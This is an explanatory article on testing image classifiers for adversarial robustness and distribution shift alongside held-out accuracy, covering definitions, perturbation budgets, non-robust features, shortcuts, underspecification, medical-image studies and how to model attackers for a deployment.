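# Testing image classifiers for adversarial robustness and distribution shift as well as held-out accuracy

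## Held-out accuracy, adversarial accuracy and accuracy under shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, programs with many numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts to fit labelled examples. Developers usually judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on images that it was not trained on but that come from the same source as the training images. Held-out accuracy does not cover two situations that may well arise in use. Someone may deliberately alter an image to make the classifier get it wrong, and adversarial accuracy measures how often the classifier still answers correctly. The images may also come from a different source, such as another camera or hospital, and accuracy under shift measures how often the classifier answers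 correctly on those images. A classifier can score well on one of these measures and very badly on another.

### From pixels to a test score

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A colour image holds a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The network turns this list into one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. In the notation of Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, the network is a function f that takes d numbers and returns C scores, and the prediction for an image x is

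$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\, f(x)_c .$$

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low score. A big network can fit its training images so closely that its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on other images. Developers therefore hold some labelled images out of training and test on those.

CIFAR-10 is the smaller of two datasets that recur throughout research on robustness. It has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and consists of 3,072 numbers. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the test set contains exactly 1,000 randomly selected images of each class.

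ImageNet is far larger. Researchers mostly use the part of it that served an annual recognition contest, which began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the contest drew entrants from more than fifty institutions. The classification task has 1,000 categories, and ImageNet lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images for it. Under ImageNet's published 2012 rules, the organisers kept the test labels secret and removed any duplicates between the training and evaluation images. Entrants could name up to five categories per image, so two error rates are in common use. Top-1 error is the share of images whose first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share whose true category is not among the five best guesses. Because the test labels were secret, many researchers scored their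 networks on the validation images instead, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments. If a whole field tunes its methods against the same visible images for years, those images are no longer strictly unseen, a problem that Torralba and Efros call "creeping overfitting" in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*.

Using a test score to predict future performance relies on the assumption that the training images, the test images and the images in use are all independent draws from one probability distribution, here called P, over pairs of an image x and its correct label y. If this holds, the test score differs from the true probability of a correct answer only by sampling error, which is small. For a classifier that gets 90% of 10,000 test images right, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. Randomly splitting one collection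 makes the assumption approximately true of the training and test images, but does not make it true of the images in use. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, notes that textbook methods assume identical training and test distributions. The book opens with a case where this assumption is clearly doubtful, in which a camera company has written recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for use on other makes. A held-out test on the company's own photographs would not measure how well the software works on photographs from those other cameras.

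### The three definitions

Held-out accuracy is the probability of a correct answer under the training distribution:

$$\text{held-out accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big(\hat{y}(x) = y\big).$$

For adversarial accuracy, let Δ be the set of changes that an attacker may add to an image. Then

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big(\hat{y}(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta\big).$$

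The images still come from P, but an image now counts as correct only if no permitted change makes the classifier fail on it. The words "for every" must be inside the probability. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, quote a common formulation that puts the worst case outside. Read literally, it requires the attacker to apply the same change to every image. Suppose a test set has two images, and the classifier fails on each under one particular change that doesn't make it fail on the other. A single shared change can cause only one failure, so that formula gives 50%. An attacker who can choose a different change for each image causes both failures, so the adversarial accuracy is zero. Real attackers can do this, so the per-image definition is the right one for an evaluation. Croce and colleagues also use it.

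Adversarial accuracy can never exceed held-out accuracy, because the attacker may also leave an image unchanged. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard for the usual kinds of Δ, even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large networks. Testers instead run attacks, which search for a change to each image that makes the classifier get it wrong, and report the share of images it still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy, so a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

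Logistic regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers, avoids this uncertainty because a formula gives the most damaging change directly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the altered ones, when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range. That is a large change, but the digits are close to pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

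Accuracy under shift looks like held-out accuracy with another distribution, Q, in place of P:

$$\text{accuracy under shift} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big(\hat{y}(x) = y\big).$$

Accuracy under shift is the classifier's average accuracy on images from a new distribution Q, not its accuracy in the worst case. One way to build a Q is to take images from P and apply to each a corruption such as fog, blur or sensor noise, chosen at random rather than to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. This is essentially what Hendrycks and Dietterich do.

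Accuracy under shift need not be lower than held-out accuracy either, because Q may be easier than P. In 2011 Torralba and Efros trained the same kind of classifier on each of six image collections and tested it on all six. They scored it by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain an object above images that do not. For cars, the mean score fell from 53.4 on the collection used for training to 27.5 on the others. Yet a classifier trained on ImageNet to recognize people scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other collections, largely because two of them were easy. A change in score between P and Q therefore reflects the difficulty of the images as well as the quality of the classifier.

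Worst-case changes to an image cause far more errors than random changes of the same size, because random changes mostly cancel out while an attacker chooses changes that add up. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added to every pixel, up to the same limit as in their attack. These networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

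All three formulas count correct answers rather than stable ones. Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*. A classifier that returns the same class for every image is perfectly stable, yet on the CIFAR-10 test set its held-out and adversarial accuracy would both be only 10%. They propose a measure based on how closely a model's confidence agrees across two versions of the same data. The objection is fair if the aim is to isolate robustness as a property of the model. But someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier still needs its answers to be correct, so accuracy remains the quantity to start from, provided the held-out figure is reported alongside the other two.

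### Norms and budgets

The set Δ needs a precise boundary, otherwise an attacker could simply replace a cat with a dog. A threat model supplies it by stating what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. In most research the "how much" is a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which caps the size of the change δ as measured by a norm. Two norms dominate:

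$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number. Software commonly rescales colour values from 0–255 to 0–1, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps on the original scale. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208, and can change every other pixel within the same limits at the same time. Values must stay between 0 and 255, so a red value of 3 can fall only to 0.

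The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, and a limit on it restricts the total change. Croce and colleagues use an l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. This lets an attacker change all 3,072 numbers by about 2.3 steps each, or a single number by 127 steps, half the scale. A change of 8 steps to every number, which the l-infinity budget allows, has an l2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. Neither budget contains the other, and an epsilon can't be interpreted without its norm and pixel scale. A third norm, l1, adds up the absolute changes. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), attacks under an l1 limit change a few pixels strongly, like grains of salt and pepper, while l2 and l-infinity attacks change all of them slightly.

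The usual l-infinity budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They rest on the judgement that changes within these limits leave the true label the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image discards any finer detail, but the usual budgets are too large for that argument to justify them. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. A classifier that withstands changes of up to 8/255 may still fail when someone puts a sticker on the object.

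The main way to raise adversarial accuracy is adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for a permitted change that raises the loss on an image, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) express this training as choosing parameters θ to minimise the average, over images from P, of the highest loss that any change in Δ can cause.

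### Shifted images and unknown classes

A distribution shift is any difference between training and use, not caused by an attacker, in the images or in how the images relate to their labels. In the simplest case, covariate shift, only the images change. For example, the photographs may get darker, but a given photograph still has the same correct label. The correct label for a given image can also change. Krizhevsky specifies that "truck" in CIFAR-10 means only big trucks and that pickup trucks belong to neither "truck" nor "automobile". If a user counts pickups as trucks, the correct label for a pickup image changes even though the image is the same.

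That example is close to a separate problem, images that belong to none of the classes. The literature calls both problems "out-of-distribution", which causes much confusion. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) distinguishes them by the response each requires. A classifier with a "phone" class should still label a phone with a smashed screen as a phone, even if every phone in its training data was intact. It should reject an image of an object that belongs to none of its classes. Accuracy can't measure this, because every answer counts as an error when none of the classes is correct. Unknown classes therefore need a test of rejection, separate from accuracy under shift.

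### How two lines of research grew apart

Spam filtering was an early example in both lines of research. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen word changes could get a message past a linear spam filter while leaving it readable. This work belonged to computer security, where researchers expect opponents to adapt, and by 2007 it had its own workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A year earlier, NIPS had hosted a workshop on learning when training and test inputs have different distributions, which led to the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The book's preface also uses the example of a spam filter, one that took years to build and may no longer work because the types of spam have changed, but it presents this as a change in the statistics rather than an opponent's move. One chapter, by Amir Globerson and colleagues, combines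 the two views by modeling the shift as the work of an adversary who deletes the most useful features.

Two lines of research led to adversarial examples in image recognition at about the same time. Biggio's group, which was studying how to evade malware and spam detectors, used the gradient of a classifier (the direction in which its output changes fastest) to fool models that recognise handwritten digits. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks learn, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. Biggio and Roli write that Szegedy's group expected visible changes to the objects or the background but found changes that people could hardly see. Szegedy's result was the one that drew wide attention, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats it as the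 starting point for a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

Research on distribution shift developed separately from research on adversarial attacks. In 2011, Torralba and Efros found virtually no papers that trained on one image collection and tested on another, and the benchmarks later built for such tests did not include adversarial attacks. As late as 2023, Spratling wrote that nearly all studies examined one form of robustness in isolation. But adversarial studies usually reported held-out accuracy as well. RobustBench covers both attacked and corrupted images but ranks models on a separate leaderboard for each.

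## Why a classifier can pass the held-out test and fail elsewhere

Any cue that predicts the label in the training images helps a network lower its loss, even if a person would consider the cue irrelevant, so the network comes to depend on it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that nothing in ordinary training favours a cat's ears over another pattern that predicts the label equally well. The held-out images come from the same source as the training images, so the same cues predict their labels, and a network that depends on a fragile or accidental cue loses no accuracy on the held-out test. It fails when somebody alters the cue, or when the cue no longer predicts the label in new images.

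### A toy model with one strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised a classification problem simple enough to work out by hand. With round numbers put in, it runs as follows. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each "image" consists of 101 numbers. One of them, the strong feature, equals the label 90% of the time. The other 100 are weak features, independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

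$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.9\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.1\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{101} \sim \mathcal{N}(0.2\,y,\ 1).$$

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 58% of the time. Averaging all 100 keeps the mean at 0.2y but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. The mean is now two standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label with probability Φ(2), or about 97.7%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 90%, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the averaging classifier.

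An attacker who can move each number by up to 0.4 can push every weak feature towards the wrong class. This changes each weak feature's mean from 0.2y to −0.2y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. A change of 0.4 is less than half the standard deviation of a weak feature, so none of the altered numbers looks unusual. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so moving it by 0.4 can't change its sign, and the classifier that uses it still gets 90%.

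Even without an attacker, either classifier's accuracy can fall to 50%, the same as guessing, when the data come from a new source. This happens to the averaging classifier if the weak features now have a mean of zero whatever the label, and to the classifier that depends on the strong feature if that feature now agrees with the label only half the time.

| Condition | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
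|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 97.7% | 90% |
| Attack with a budget of 0.4 | 2.3% | 90% |
| Shift: weak features lose their signal | 50% | 90% |
| Shift: strong feature loses its signal | 97.7% | 50% |

The strong-feature classifier loses no accuracy under the attack but fails completely under one of the shifts. That shift does not reduce the averaging classifier's accuracy. Adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift are therefore distinct properties.

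Combining the two kinds of feature does not get round the attack. The best possible combination reaches 98.8% on held-out data, but the attack cuts it to about 7%. Tsipras and colleagues prove a general limit. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's held-out error is e, then its adversarial accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e ,$$

provided the budget is at least twice the mean of the weak features. With p at 0.9 this is 9e, so a classifier with 99% held-out accuracy can have an adversarial accuracy of at most 9%.

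Some attacked examples look exactly like unaltered examples of the other class. Take an example with label +1 whose strong feature is correct. After the attack, its weak features have the distribution of the −1 class, so a classifier can't distinguish it from an unaltered −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, which is right for only one of them. The attacked examples are nine times as common as the unaltered ones they resemble, so accepting one more percentage point of held-out error can raise adversarial accuracy by at most nine points.

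In this tradeoff, ordinary training favors held-out accuracy over robustness. Tsipras and colleagues show that when the weak features are at least twice as strong as these, and the perturbation budget is correspondingly larger, a standard linear classifier has held-out accuracy above 99% and adversarial accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training on the same problem yields a classifier whose held-out and adversarial accuracy both equal p.

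### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues turned the contrast between strong and weak features into a general definition. For a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

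$$\text{useful: } \ \mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature, in this sense, is useful but not robustly useful. The average of the weak features in the toy model is an example of a non-robust feature. Before scaling, its expected product with the label is 0.2 on unaltered data and −0.2 under attack.

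To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else predicted the labels. They picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as a frog labelled "truck". A new network trained on these pictures still got 63.3% of the original, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the figure was 87.9%.

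A harder variant of the experiment replaced the random targets with a fixed rule, so that every image of one class received the label of the same other class. The visible content of the training images now consistently predicted the wrong class, yet the trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The changes that fooled the original network must therefore have carried information about the classes that also applies to unaltered images. This also suggests why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features.

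Some adversarial examples fool mainly the network they were made to attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked one network and measured how much the same altered images changed the answers of four others, trained identically from different random starting points. When the attack could alter the image only slightly, a sizeable share of the successful attacks hardly affected the other four, and the researchers class these as bugs in one particular network. When larger alterations were allowed, most attacks changed features that all the networks used. Random crops, flips and colour changes restored the correct answer for about 86% of examples deliberately made not to transfer to other networks, whereas examples from an ordinary attack kept their false label about 95% of the time.

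The usefulness of non-robust features is also disputed. According to *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that these features help only when a network learns from labelled examples, and not under other ways of learning from images. That limits how far one can call them real properties of the world. The 63.3% figure still holds for classifiers trained on labels, which is the usual case.

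In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that contained mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, and found that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a slightly different construction and a budget of 8/255, and got an adversarial accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, so cleaning the data this way is not yet a substitute for adversarial training. They conclude that such datasets still contain non-robust features.

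### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Well-known examples from photographs include snow behind wolves and a copyright tag on pictures of horses, and researchers have found others in systems used in hospitals and on roads. Networks are prone to learning shortcuts because they tend to learn the simplest cue that predicts the training labels.

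Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, planted shortcuts in their datasets, which makes the effect on the held-out score easy to follow. One dataset contains microscope images of healthy tissue and tissue with breast cancer metastases, taken from two hospitals whose images differ in tint. They selected the images so that 98% of the healthy ones came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. A network trained on 800 of these images scored 99.0% on 200 validation images selected in the same way. Only four of the validation images broke the pattern, so a classifier that used only the tint would have scored 98%.

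They then tested the network on 6,800 images in which tint and diagnosis were unrelated. It got 55.3% right, barely better than guessing, and only 9.2% on the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Neither the training score nor the validation score showed this weakness. Accuracy on the training images had been perfect, even on the 16 that broke the pattern, because the network was large enough to memorise them.

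A correlation of 98% in a set of 1,000 images is an extreme case, and the loss of accuracy depends on how easy the shortcut is to learn. In a test on celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and the planted shortcut was the person's gender, a more complicated cue than a tint. The network's accuracy was 92.0% on validation but averaged 72.7% over the four groups.

Shortcuts and non-robust features overlap but are not the same. Another of Delzer and Bender's networks had to judge the brightness of a small square but relied on the brightness of the background instead. An attacker limited to 8/255 can't turn a dark background into a bright one, so a classifier that uses this shortcut could have high adversarial accuracy. It would still fail once backgrounds stopped matching the labels, as the strong-feature classifier does in the toy model. Conversely, a pattern too faint for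 people to see may well stay linked to the label across many sources of images and harm the classifier only under attack.

### Underspecification

A shortcut sometimes adds real accuracy on the held-out data. For example, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions record a doctor's judgement that the image alone may not contain. Any classifier trained to be as accurate as possible on such data will use the marks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different failure, in which several sets of cues give equal held-out accuracy and nothing in the training data favours one over another. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that perform equally well on held-out data. Which one a developer gets then depends on arbitrary details such as the random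 seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training images.

They tested this by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with identical code and data but different random seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on about 300 million other images, varying the seed only in the final stage of training. They then ran stress tests, which use images designed to probe a particular behaviour. Some used the most severe level of the artificial corruptions devised by Hendrycks and Dietterich, and another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

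| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies have almost the same accuracy on the validation images. On pixelated images, the spread between ResNet-50 copies is more than 20 times as large, and a gap of five percentage points between two of them would not be unusual. For changed brightness and for ObjectNet, the spread is only a few times that on the validation images. Held-out accuracy did not predict which copies would be most accurate on corrupted images, since every correlation was statistically compatible with zero. For ObjectNet, the correlation among the BiT copies was moderate, at 0.47. All these networks have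 nearly the same held-out accuracy, but among networks that differ widely in it, accuracy under shift usually rises with held-out accuracy.

Classifiers with equal scores can also give different answers on the same images. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16.0% of the ImageNet validation images and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical networks. They trained ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more from one another on the new camera than on the ordinary test set (p = 0.007). Two of the copies were nearly identical in how well their stated confidence matched the actual frequency of disease on the four familiar camera types, but they differed clearly on the new one. The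 evidence from a classifier of skin conditions is weaker. Accuracy varied between copies by more than sampling noise would explain for only one of the four skin types the researchers examined, and they call that result exploratory.

A stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested. If the developer retrains the network, even with the same code and data, the tester has to run the stress tests again.

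### Non-robust features in medical images

Ilyas and colleagues used everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, applied the same method to medical images and measured held-out accuracy, accuracy under corruption and adversarial accuracy for the same networks. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), slices of CT scans (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). Because some diagnoses are much rarer than others, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

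For each dataset they trained three networks of the same design. One learned from the original images in the ordinary way and could use any feature. A second learned from non-robust features only, and its training set took three steps to build:

1. They kept the training images that the ordinary network classified correctly, and picked a random target class for each.
2. They altered each image by at most 4/255 per colour value, using a 100-step search that follows the gradient of the loss, until the ordinary network assigned it to the target class.
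3. They labelled the altered image with the target class.

A radiologist would see familiar images with wrong labels. The new network started from random parameters, so it could not bring in features learned elsewhere. It was tested on the original images with the correct labels. The third network, which relied mainly on robust features, was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the loss when the network's output changes between an image and its altered version.

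The networks trained on non-robust features alone did far better than guessing on all five datasets. They reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary networks had the highest held-out accuracy on every dataset. The adversarially trained networks scored 2 to 12 percentage points lower than the ordinary ones, reaching 76.08% compared with 88.55% on PathMNIST and 72.60% compared with 82.90% on OctMNIST.

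The adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one on corrupted images, reversing their order on the held-out test. Mouton and colleagues used ready-made versions of the test sets with added noise, blur, compression, altered contrast and similar defects, and averaged the results. Accuracy on PathMNIST fell to 24.89% for the ordinary network and 45.78% for the adversarially trained one. On OctMNIST it fell to 27.72% and 60.90%, respectively. A buyer who compared only the held-out scores would have picked the network that does much worse on degraded images.

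The gap was widest under attack. Against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with a budget of 4/255, the ordinary networks and those trained on non-robust features kept at most 0.04%. The adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%:

| Adversarially trained network for | Held-out (%) | Under attack (%) | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrganSMNIST | 73.7 | 67.9 | 5.8 |
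| PneumoniaMNIST | 83.7 | 73.9 | 9.8 |
| BreastMNIST | 74.8 | 64.8 | 10.0 |
| OctMNIST | 72.6 | 59.0 | 13.6 |
| PathMNIST | 76.1 | 57.5 | 18.6 |

PneumoniaMNIST was the exception to the pattern under corruption: adversarial training did not give the best result, and the network trained only on non-robust features performed well. So a feature that an attacker can easily reverse may still survive ordinary image defects, as can happen in the toy model. On the other datasets, Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' drop in performance under corruption to non-robust features, mainly because the networks trained only on those features had similar drops. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since adversarial training may change a network in other ways too.

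The researchers list several limits. The images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and all the networks used the same convolutional design. The corruptions were artificial, so the results don't show how the networks would perform on images from another hospital. They also did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap. Doubling the budget to 8/255 lowered the held-out accuracy of the adversarially trained networks slightly further but did not change the overall pattern.

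### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training typically lowers held-out accuracy, as it did in Mouton's experiments, and the loss grows with the attack budget. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions trained against l2 attacks. On the ImageNet validation images, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 76.15%, while the adversarially trained versions had 73.2% with a budget of 0.5, 70.4% with a budget of 1 and 62.8% with a budget of 3.

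These losses are net figures. With a budget of 1, only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of the images, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 4.3% to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary network even on unaltered images. In support, they found that removing fine detail from the images in that 4.3% let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of them correctly. Some of the 4.3% probably reflects the disagreement that arises between any two networks, since D'Amour's identically trained copies disagreed on 16% of the same images.

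Researchers disagree about whether making a classifier adversarially robust must lower its held-out accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues argue that this tradeoff can be inherent. In their toy model, the limit on adversarial accuracy follows from the data distribution itself, so it would remain even with infinite data. Their experiments on handwritten digits support this argument. Adversarial training raised held-out accuracy when there were few training images, because it acted like extra data, but lowered it once the training set was large enough. One objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

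The toy model shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they do in photographs. Ilyas and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the toy model, describe a very similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training doesn't find it. Other work points to a shortage of data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites results showing that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that additional unlabelled images have improved the balance between accuracy and robustness.

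The strongest theoretical result on this side comes from Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. For two classes and a classifier that can draw any boundary between them, they prove a limit on how far adversarial training moves the boundary from that of the most accurate possible classifier. The distance is at most proportional to ε if the best boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. They measure accuracy by this distance, not by the share of correct answers. They also report Nakkiran's earlier proposal that accuracy is lost because the classifiers are too simple to be both accurate and robust.

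The price is data. With a finite training set, the guarantee of Morris and colleagues calls for a number of examples that grows like

$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^{-Cd},$$

where d is the number of values in an image and C is a constant between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, halving the budget would multiply the required number of examples by at least 2 to the power 4,608. No one could collect that many. The condition is enough for the proof to work and may be far more than real images need, but it does show that "enough data" could be out of reach in practice. It also weakens the evidence from Tsipras's experiments, since even their largest training sets were tiny by this standard.

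The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different budgets. The theorem of Morris and colleagues is most informative when ε is small, while the limit in the toy model applies only once the attacker can reverse the weak features completely. If the attacker in the toy model can move each number by only 0.05 instead of 0.4, the averaging classifier is still 93.3% accurate under attack, and it beats the strong feature both with and without an attack. Accuracy and robustness conflict only when the budget exceeds about 0.07.

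For real images, nobody knows how large the perturbation budget can get before it wipes out cues that carry real information, and this affects what a developer should do about a loss of accuracy. If the training set is too small, more images should reduce the loss. If the budget is large enough to wipe out those cues, more images won't help, and the developer has to decide whether attacks of that size are likely enough to justify accepting the loss.

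## Choosing attacks and shifts that match the place of use

The likelihood and form of an attack depend on where the classifier will run, and so do the shifts worth testing. Fog, for example, matters for a car's camera but not for an X-ray machine. A tester therefore begins with a written description of the deployment that covers where the images come from, who handles them before classification, what happens after each answer, and who would benefit from a wrong one. Each item should lead to a test or a stated reason for omitting one.

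### Describing the attacker

The choice of attack starts with the attacker's motive, because people rarely bother with an attack that gains them nothing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes several possible motives. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match gains whenever a copyright filter fails to match the stream, so any wrong answer will do, and the attack is "untargeted". Someone who has to pass as a particular employee at a face-recognition gate needs one specific wrong answer, so the attack is "targeted". Untargeted attacks are easier, so a tester who runs only targeted ones will overestimate the classifier's robustness.

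Some attackers have a motive to fool a classifier but also have a simpler method than an adversarial example. A driver who wants to avoid fines from traffic cameras could print an adversarial licence plate, but this might achieve nothing because people can review the photographs. A retractable cover or fake mud would stop both the camera and the reviewer from reading the plate.

The formula for adversarial accuracy hands the attacker a random test image and allows a small change to it. Many real attackers can pick their own image, or change it as much as they like provided it still serves their purpose. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases:

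| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of an image that the attacker did not choose | They found no convincing one |
| The content of an image that the attacker did not choose | A pirated boxing match, which viewers will watch even if somebody has cropped or re-filmed it |
| An ordinary look, so that nobody nearby gets suspicious | A banned visitor who walks past guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
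| A message or function, in any image | An advertisement that a spammer draws as a picture |
| Nothing | A thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition |

The choice of attack also depends on how an attacker can reach the classifier. Someone who uploads a file controls every pixel value, though the platform may then resize and compress the image. A pixel budget over the whole image suits only this case. Someone who prints a sticker can't control the light, the distance or the camera angle, so the test needs visible patches at several distances. Someone who can change the whole scene may not need a sticker, because a bag over a stop sign hides it completely. Testing for this needs images with covered or missing objects.

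People who spread AI-generated images gain when the images pass as real, and they have full control of the files, so detectors of these images face motivated attackers. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) tested one detector in a laboratory simulation of sharing on social platforms. It reports the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random fake image a higher "fake" score than a random real one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Under attack it fell from 0.996 to 0.705, and the share of fakes that passed as real rose from 5.5% to 78%. The size of the drop is uncertain, because a second evaluation in the same paper, with the same detector and type of attack, found an AUC of 0.938 and 35.6% of fakes passing. The reported accuracy under attack, 88.5%, is also too high for a test set that is half fake, because missing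 78% of the fakes would limit accuracy to 61%.

Attackers with white-box access have the network's parameters and can compute gradients, while those with black-box access can only submit images and see the answers. Attackers with neither can design an attack on a public network and hope that it transfers. Gilmer and colleagues quote older advice from security research to assume that very little will stay secret, along with a warning that assuming an all-knowing attacker makes the assessment too pessimistic.

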